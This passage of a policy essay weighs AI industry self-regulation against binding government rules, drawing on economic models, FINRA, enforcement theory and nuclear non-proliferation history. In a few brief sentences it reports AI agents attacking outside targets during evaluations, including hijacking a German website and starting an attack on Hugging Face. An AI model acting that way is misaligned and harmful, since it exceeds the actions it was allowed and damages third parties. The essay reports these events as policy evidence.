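AI companies are trying to write common standards too. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical criteria so that institutions in different countries can trust one another's assessments. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in a "Paris call" that promises common technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and that nobody has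 yet explained how the promises will be enforced.

### The fear of a political regulator

Gadinis's main objection to an AI agency is that the President would control it. He reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gadinis takes this as a warning that an official the President can fire at will might block a critic's model or approve a friend's, regardless of the test results.

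Events in June had already made companies nervous. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies complained the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

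These events show how arbitrary a government can be, but they do not show that a private body would prevent arbitrary action. In June the government used powers it already had, without an AI regulator, and it would keep those powers if the industry regulated itself. A respected private test might still make an arbitrary order harder to defend.

Libertarians have welcomed the voluntary approach with some reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but added that it left other questions unanswered.

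### Restraint to avoid a law

Companies may also restrain themselves because they expect lawmakers to regulate them otherwise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) works out when this benefits the public as well as the firms.

The model is a game in stages. Polluting firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers, who suffer from the pollution, then decide whether to organise and press for a law. Organising takes resources, because people have to inform themselves and find allies. If they do organise, both sides spend money on influencing the government, and the outcome determines how strict the law is. Finally, the firms compete to sell their products. The model assumes that everyone looks ahead, that consumers can see how much the firms have cleaned up, and that firms cannot undo the cleanup once the threat of a law has passed.

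Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that a law would bring 50 units of clean-up, each worth 1 to the public. Campaigning for it would cost the public 15, for a net gain of 35. If the firms voluntarily clean up 36 units, the public does better by not campaigning. Suppose also that each unit costs the firms 0.8 and that fighting the law would cost them another 5. The law would then cost them 45 in total, compared with 28.8 for the voluntary clean-up. Both sides are better off without the law because neither has to pay for a political fight.

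The size of the offer depends on how easily the public can organise. If a campaign cost 60, nobody would start one and the firms would not need to offer anything. If it cost nothing, the firms would have to offer all 50 units and would save only their own lobbying costs. In the full model, voluntary action also changes the law that a later campaign could win, so Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett prove their result only under certain conditions. Roughly, early action by the firms must not leave consumers worse off if they later seek a law.

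In the example, self-governance produces 36 units of clean-up, compared with 50 under the law. Consumers accept this because they save the cost of campaigning. People who live abroad or have not yet been born suffer from the remaining pollution but save nothing, so the bargain may be bad for them. This matters for technologies whose worst accidents could cross borders. An industry can also avoid a law with less clean-up by making campaigns harder to win.

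To test the theory, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used American data on toxic chemical releases from the late 1980s and early 1990s. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, since people who have already organised can campaign more easily. Firms reduced their releases more where membership was higher, as the theory predicts. But conservation groups can also sue polluters, organise boycotts or push officials to enforce existing laws, so the correlation does not prove that firms were trying to avoid new laws. Moreover, the public could see the releases only because a 1986 federal law required factories to report them.

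### The Hassabis plan

The leading proposal for AI self-governance is the FINRA-style body that Hassabis suggested on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would operate under federal oversight. It would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "frontier-class". These models would be covered whether they were open or closed and whichever country they came from. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

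The thirty-day review before release would be voluntary at first. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would work with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was at stake. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, and check whether people could read the model's reasoning. The companies would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

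The industry would provide most of the money, because testing at this scale needs a lot of computing power and expensive staff. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the body's board, to keep the companies from controlling it. He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger becomes serious enough.

A review before release would come too late to prevent some accidents. In July, OpenAI agents attacked outside targets during the company's own evaluations. Hassabis encourages developers to maintain strong internal security, but his thirty-day test alone would not have covered those attacks.

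Satya Nadella of Microsoft quickly endorsed the plan, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. According to Kahn, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, thought it better than direct government control. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic but asked for a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by Claims Journal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing that plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

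### From federal oversight to a private body

On 15 September OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Nine days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026) relays this report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but says her publication has not verified it. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

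The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same story, 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. Their plan covers testing by outsiders before release, reporting safety incidents and accrediting auditors. By late September they had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to others. They expected to exclude Meta and many developers of open models from the first round of assessments.

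In early December 2026 the authority still appeared to be only a plan. The federal government continued to rely on voluntary measures while a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, worked on recommendations due in February 2027. Clayton had cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He was also considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

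The theory of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett fits part of this history. When the threat of federal action weakened, the companies planned a body with less outside control. The Democratic victories in the November elections made a law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so the theory would now predict that the industry will offer stricter self-regulation. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded on 30 November by asking Congress to let the government halt dangerous models. The theory assumes that firms act together to avoid a law, but a leading AI company may want a law that also restrains its rivals.

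### What SEC approval adds

Under the Securities Exchange Act, FINRA must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and has to approve most of the important changes before they take effect. Minor changes can take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself and overturn its penalties. A contested proposal can take up to 240 days, so FINRA gives up some of the speed that makes self-governance attractive.

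In return for accepting SEC supervision, FINRA gets powers that a private AI authority would lack. Federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to join FINRA, whereas Meta could stay out of the AI authority. The SEC can also reject a FINRA rule that favours large firms, but no public official would have to approve the AI authority's rules. The head of the Canadian company Cohere has already accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel. Supervision also gives a self-regulator some protection under antitrust law when it punishes a member. Without that protection, the AI authority might hesitate to expel anyone. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions, according to Fladgate.

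Even with these advantages, FINRA can be lenient. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, on FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

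If the SEC supervises the AI authority, the President may gain influence over it, as Gadinis fears, but without any supervisor the authority can do little to a company that refuses to cooperate. The accounting profession found a compromise in 2009, when a group of public authorities including the SEC and the European Commission gained a veto over who sits on the international standards board, but no power over the standards themselves. A similar arrangement could protect AI standards from any one president, although governments would still have to pass laws to bind companies that had not agreed to the standards.

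## The case for binding government rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies building a dangerous technology will take more risk than the public would accept, because other people bear much of the harm. They doubt that lawsuits or industry codes can fully correct this. Many also think the public has a right to decide which risks companies may impose on it, even if the companies would decide wisely.

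### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call a cost that a business imposes on outsiders an externality. In nineteenth-century California, for example, gold miners blasted away hillsides with jets of water. They kept the gold, and the Sacramento Valley suffered the damage. A court order effectively ended the practice in 1884, but by then the destruction was plain to see, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Coal miners waited even longer for protection, since doctors had identified black lung by the mid-nineteenth century but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969.

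Anderljung and colleagues think AI needs guardrails for the same reason. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model early, but the early release has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack costing other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, so the public would want the developer to wait, but a developer that pays for none of the harm profits from releasing early.

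Lawsuits can make a developer pay for some of the harm it causes. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, points out in *Slippery slop* that laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such cases proceed past the initial stage. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer in the example is worth $1 billion, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything costs it $10 million on average. That is less than the $30 million it gains, so the threat of lawsuits would not persuade it to wait even if courts never made mistakes.

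The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The largest AI companies are worth far more than $1 billion, so the problem arises for them only when the harm is enormous. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell also observed that a firm may escape a lawsuit if nobody can trace the harm to it. But he thought lawsuits had an advantage over regulation where firms understood the risks much better than officials did. AI seems to meet all of these conditions, so his analysis supports using both lawsuits and regulation. Khan also wants both, and asks lawmakers to consider compulsory testing and independent supervision.

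### Why an industry may not restrain itself

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why firms rarely take on safety costs voluntarily. A firm that spends money on safety without a return has higher costs than its rivals, who can undercut it. Its shareholders may replace managers who keep spending. Customers and campaigners can make restraint profitable, but only if they can tell which firms are careful. Often they can't, and they target the largest firm instead. A careful firm that publishes detailed data about itself may only give them more to criticise.

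When outsiders cannot tell firms apart, each firm is tempted to free ride on the industry's shared reputation. Suppose ten firms can each spend $3 million on safety, and each firm's spending improves that reputation enough to earn each of the ten an extra $1 million. If they all spend, each earns an extra $10 million and spends $3 million, for a profit of $7 million. A firm that stops while the other nine continue makes $9 million. Every firm can see this, but if they all stop, none of them earns anything extra.

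Firms could agree to penalize any member that stops following their shared rules, within the limits of antitrust law, but a member that dislikes the penalty can leave. Every major frontier AI developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, according to an article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication. But the forum has no legal authority, and membership is voluntary.

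Lenox suggests that the largest firms, which lose most from a bad industry reputation, may keep a voluntary scheme going while others free ride. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of pollution control, in which part of the industry joins the scheme and total industry profits are higher than they would otherwise be. But society pays more than it needs to for the clean-up, presumably because firms outside the scheme don't make even their cheapest reductions.

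Voluntary schemes can also attract firms with poor records, which gain the most from being able to tell a court that their membership shows they took proper care. That protection then gives them less reason to spend money on improvements. Lenox and his colleagues found signs of both problems in the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

They also compared four trade-association programmes in a sample of more than 4,000 American firms. One programme tended to attract dirtier firms and another cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Expulsion is a plausible explanation, but four programmes are too few to establish it, and Lenox presents it as speculation.

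Lenox thinks well-designed industry schemes are promising, especially for global problems that no single state can police. He suggests that governments could help by publishing reliable data on each firm's performance or by threatening to regulate. Both depend on state power, so his evidence supports combining industry and government rules more than it supports leaving industry alone.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

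In October 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a "lighter touch" in regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Societies accept such bargains, for example by allowing cars. But voters have no say in when OpenAI releases a model, whereas they can change the speed limit.

In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) calls for democratic oversight of AI that includes workers and civil society. This argument would hold even if the companies judged safety perfectly. Khan objects that self-regulation assumes America cannot manage risk through democratic government, although the country has regulated railways and nuclear energy.

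A statute only partly answers the democratic objection. An American company's mistake may harm people abroad, who can't vote for Congress. Khan also complains that political money blocks even popular bipartisan bills. A legislature that serves its donors has a weaker claim to speak for the public, though probably still a stronger one than a company's board.

A statute can restrain officials as well as companies, which partly answers the fear that a president would misuse an AI regulator. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider "presidential regulation", such as the informal deals over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026, less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. A law could specify when officials may block a model and let the developer appeal to a court, though it would not stop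 a president from privately pressuring the agency.

### Regulators who know less than the companies

Anderljung and colleagues think a government needs three things to regulate frontier AI: a process for setting and updating safety standards, a registration and reporting system that shows officials what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. An authority could penalise violators, or the government could require developers to hold a licence to release a model and perhaps even to train one. At a minimum, the standards would require developers to assess each model's risks, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. The paper also warns against overregulation. Several of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so some people inside the industry also doubted self-regulation.

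Defenders of self-governance reply that officials know too little to write good standards and would take too long to revise them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They distinguish general principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to run a particular test in a particular way. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

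One proposal is for the law to start mainly with principles. Developers would work out how to satisfy them, under close watch from regulators and outside experts, and the government would add more specific rules as it gained expertise. This division of labour makes sense if judging a safety practice is easier than inventing one, just as a food inspector can tell that a kitchen is dirty without being able to run a restaurant.

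But regulators who know very little may believe whatever developers tell them. The approach gives regulators wide discretion before they have many experts, which is why Schuett and colleagues call building expertise urgent. Their advice also assumes, among other things, that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. If some of their assumptions are wrong, they say, more detailed rules might be better from the start.

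### A law that also binds competitors

In reply to the careful-actor argument, supporters of binding rules say that if the law makes a careful company and its rivals take the same care, the rivals can no longer win business by cutting corners.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend several months testing a new model or rush it out. The table gives one company's profit in millions of dollars, using invented numbers, and the other company faces the same choice. Both do better if neither rushes, because accidents frighten customers away.

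| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 55 | 30 |
| Company rushes | 70 | 50 |

Without a law, each company earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 50. Suppose a law requires testing, and a company that rushes pays an average of 25 in fines. Rushing then earns 45 if the rival tests and 25 if it rushes, so testing is better in either case. Both companies test and earn 55 instead of 50, so the company that wanted to test all along and its less scrupulous rival both have a good reason to ask for such a law.

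In this example, however, the law deters rushing only if the expected fine exceeds $20 million. If the regulator catches only one violator in four, the actual fine must exceed $80 million. If the expected fine is only $10 million, rushing is still profitable, and a company that obeys out of principle loses business to one that treats the fine as a running cost, as the careful-actor argument predicts.

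In the careful-actor argument's terms, an effective law raises reach and lowers displacement, because careless domestic rivals can no longer take over work by skipping the tests. It does neither for foreign rivals it cannot be enforced against.

A company may also support a law for selfish reasons. If it already has a large testing department, a testing requirement costs it little but may be too expensive for a small competitor. Lenox notes that a leading firm may lobby the government to impose an industry standard on everyone, which can keep new competitors out. A careful company and one seeking a monopoly could therefore support the same bill, and the public would have trouble telling them apart.

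### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI faced this suspicion in September 2026. Eighteen months earlier, Axios had interviewed OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). The interview described how leading AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and begun to talk about growth and beating China. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough.

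Lehane wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do. They would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. The government would also track how much AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors. The rules would apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, leaving out start-ups and most open models. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

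Until then, OpenAI would support state laws, including four California bills on subjects such as AI auditors and children's use of chatbots. It had lobbied against some of these bills, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI would also develop standards with other companies, "with or without government support", but these would complement mandatory rules, not replace them.

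NDTV reported that critics close to the White House said the AI companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The timing also invited suspicion. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A Los Angeles Times columnist concluded that the industry accepts regulation "as long as it's regulation it has designed".

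The exemption for small developers weakens the charge that OpenAI wanted to burden them, though a growing company could still find the rules expensive just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI's support also went beyond publishing an essay. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described it as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. But a company can support a law in general and still work to weaken its details, and Altman asked for a lighter touch only a month later.

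OpenAI's motives matter less than the text of any law. A self-interested company can support a good rule, and the public can judge the rule by whether it would require OpenAI to do anything it would rather not do. In early December, Congress had still not passed such a law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks, but the law firm considers the outcome uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

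### The enforcement pyramid

Many people who want binding rules would still leave much of the daily work to industry. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, contains the best-known plan for combining government rules with self-governance. They recommend that a regulator first try to persuade a company that breaks a rule, and become harsher only if persuasion fails. They draw the regulator's responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because most cases should end there. The levels above it are, from lowest to highest, warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence.

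Suppose a chemical plant must test its safety valves every month, and its manager saves the company $25,000 a quarter by skipping the tests. In January an inspector discovers this, explains the danger and agrees on a date with the manager for the tests to resume. The tests have not resumed by April, so the regulator sends a written warning. In July it fines the company $20,000. The manager pays and carries on, since the fine is less than the company saves in a quarter. In October a court imposes a criminal fine of $200,000. Since January, the company has saved $75,000 and paid $220,000 in fines.

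If the manager still refuses, the regulator suspends the plant's licence for a month, which costs the plant $1 million in sales. After that, it can revoke the licence, ending a business worth $30 million. If the manager complies at any point, the inspector goes back to friendly advice.

A manager who foresaw all this would have resumed the tests in January. The threat of closure therefore makes persuasion work even if the inspector never mentions it, because without that threat the manager could listen and do nothing.

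The penalties in the middle make the threat believable. A regulator that could only close plants would be unlikely to do so over a few missed tests, because hundreds of people might lose their jobs, and the plant's manager would know the regulator was reluctant. With a full range of penalties, the regulator can escalate one small step at a time. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue against starting with severe punishment, because it can destroy the goodwill of companies that want to obey.

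The enforcement pyramid also helps answer the argument that regulation falls hardest on careful actors. Careful companies mostly get advice, so the rules place little burden on them, and inspectors have more time for careless companies.

Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to whole industries. A government can begin by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can require each company to write its own rules, which officials approve and enforce. If that fails too, it can issue direct commands backed by punishment.

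The plan depends on the regulator getting several chances. If the first violation could release a dangerous virus or an AI model that nobody can recall, it makes more sense to start with one of the strictest measures, such as requiring a licence in advance. Companies must also believe that the regulator will act. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by an adviser to the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, raises the concern that the US government has lost its ability to intervene credibly. A government that relies on a company's models for defence might be especially reluctant to shut them down.

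The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would require AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and would let the Department of Homeland Security then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even the lower fine could exceed what the smallest covered companies would earn from the system in question, about $1.4 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

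Government powers meant to be held in reserve can also grow into routine oversight. The Cato Institute writes that as the SEC's control over the financial industry's private regulators grew, the agency moved from holding "the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room", though the institute accepts that some of this expansion was justified.

In finance, an industry body has sometimes failed because its members shared an interest in breaking the rules. In the 1990s many dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting certain prices, which kept trading expensive for investors. The dealers' own association was responsible for policing them. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so, and the association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. No dealer was free riding on the others' restraint, and the investors who paid more had little influence over the association.

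Industry bodies can also overlook dangers that no single firm creates. For example, each bank may manage its own risks sensibly while all of them depend on the same kind of loan. INSEAD Knowledge recommends outside oversight of technology companies partly for this reason. Steele draws on the history of finance to argue that industry bodies should have only a narrow role in AI, and also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

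## Can rules reach those who refuse to obey? Nuclear weapons and encryption

The enforcement pyramid works on a chemical plant because a regulator can revoke the plant's licence. A foreign weapons programme has no licence to revoke, and a regulator cannot warn a programmer it cannot identify. Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons and encryption even when people would not cooperate. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons considerably but did not stop it. American export controls on encryption mainly held back American companies.

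### The physicists' secret

Physicists tried voluntary restraint before any government stepped in. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had suspected since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and he feared it could be used to make an enormously powerful bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would never work and disliked secrecy on principle.

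News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting atom also released neutrons, which could split more atoms. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, to say that physicists in New York might soon ask him to hold back results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Both groups found the neutrons in March. The French published at once. Fermi also wanted to publish, but he gave way to the majority, Szilard and Edward Teller.

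Szilard and his friends then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Joliot replied that he preferred to publish.

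Joliot believed in open science, but his group also reasoned much as AI companies now do about a pause. The French did not expect everyone to keep to the pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had probably also seen an American news release that wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already made their discovery.

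In April the French published an estimate that each splitting atom released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

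Opinions changed once the war was going badly. In June 1940, as the French army collapsed, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. He expected that authors could eventually publish with the original date attached. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government had no part in it, though an admiral had told the physicists that spring to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

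At least one of the withheld results was valuable. Some reactors need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi's group had found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he agreed after a senior colleague intervened. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

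Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor at the *Physical Review*, so the physicists needed only his cooperation to control most of what was published. Few industries have that advantage. Even with it, in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not noticed its connection with fission.

The censorship also alerted a Soviet physicist. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for responses and found none. The best-known American nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing. He inferred that they were working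 on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Even a casual reader could have noticed the change. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because secrecy left so little new research to publish. It is hard to say how much difference Flerov's letter to Stalin made, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research.

Breit's committee restricted what physicists published but left them free to do the research. American physicists went on to build the bomb Szilard had feared, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

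### Controlling the material

Governments could not make the physics secret again, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. To make either, a country has to build large, expensive plants and run them for years. The control system that developed in the 1960s and 1970s therefore concentrates on materials and equipment.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to pursue disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

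Treaty members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and they leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. This works best at sites a government has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings they had never visited. The IAEA then wrote an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to sign it.

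Export controls are the other part of the system. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment and apply them through their own laws. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, they extended the conditions to dual-use goods such as precision machine tools.

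The group addresses the same problem that troubled Joliot. An exporter that alone turns down a suspicious customer may lose the sale to a less scrupulous competitor. If nearly all the exporters apply the same conditions, the customer has few other places to buy. The rules can slow down a government that wants a bomb even if that government doesn't accept them, because the companies it needs to buy from are in countries that do.

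Exporters sometimes put other interests ahead of these rules. In 2008 the United States pressed the group to exempt India from one of its main conditions, and the group agreed even though India still had not joined the treaty.

### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters that unless his efforts succeeded, there might be ten by 1970 and "by 1975, 15 or 20" (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

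The comparison is encouraging, but Kennedy was warning people and may have exaggerated. Several countries that could have built a bomb also had their own reasons not to. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American promises of protection.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

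These studies have a selection problem. Ireland might join the treaty and never seek a bomb because it never wanted one. Another government might join reluctantly, under pressure from allies, and then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. A third might join sincerely, but its later leaders might want a bomb and fear that expelling the inspectors would give them away. The treaty restrains the second and third governments but not Ireland, yet all three look the same in the data, and none has a reason to admit that it ever wanted nuclear weapons.

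In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem by matching treaty members with non-members that had similar characteristics, including a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty. They treated each country in each year as a separate case. They found that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

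If these yearly chances stayed constant and each year were independent, about half of non-members would pursue a bomb at some point in ten years, compared with about one in nine members.

But matching can only account for factors researchers can measure. If members were less interested in nuclear weapons for some hidden reason, the treaty's effect would look larger than it was. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. The study also measures treaty membership rather than export controls, so it is only indirect evidence about chokepoints.

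### Who got through

India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nonproliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, disputed with inspectors in the early 1990s how much plutonium it had made, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is a considerable achievement, but the treaty did not stop North Korea from leaving. SIPRI estimates that North Korea may now have around 60 warheads, with material for at least 30 more.

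Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around the export controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment and took designs back to Pakistan. After helping Pakistan build its bomb, he ran a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many suppliers sold parts that also had ordinary industrial uses, and some probably did not know where the parts were going. Western intelligence services broke up the network in 2003 and 2004.

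Even with Khan as a supplier, Libya spent years and a great deal of money on its programme and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up in December 2003. Although the equipment was still obtainable, the controls had made it expensive and slow to acquire, which gave intelligence services time to notice.

### The regime in late 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main dispute was between the United States, which wanted the text to state that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran, which objected that the text no longer condemned attacks on its nuclear sites. The drafters also dropped a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected. The failure did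 not change anyone's legal obligations, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had already expired in February.

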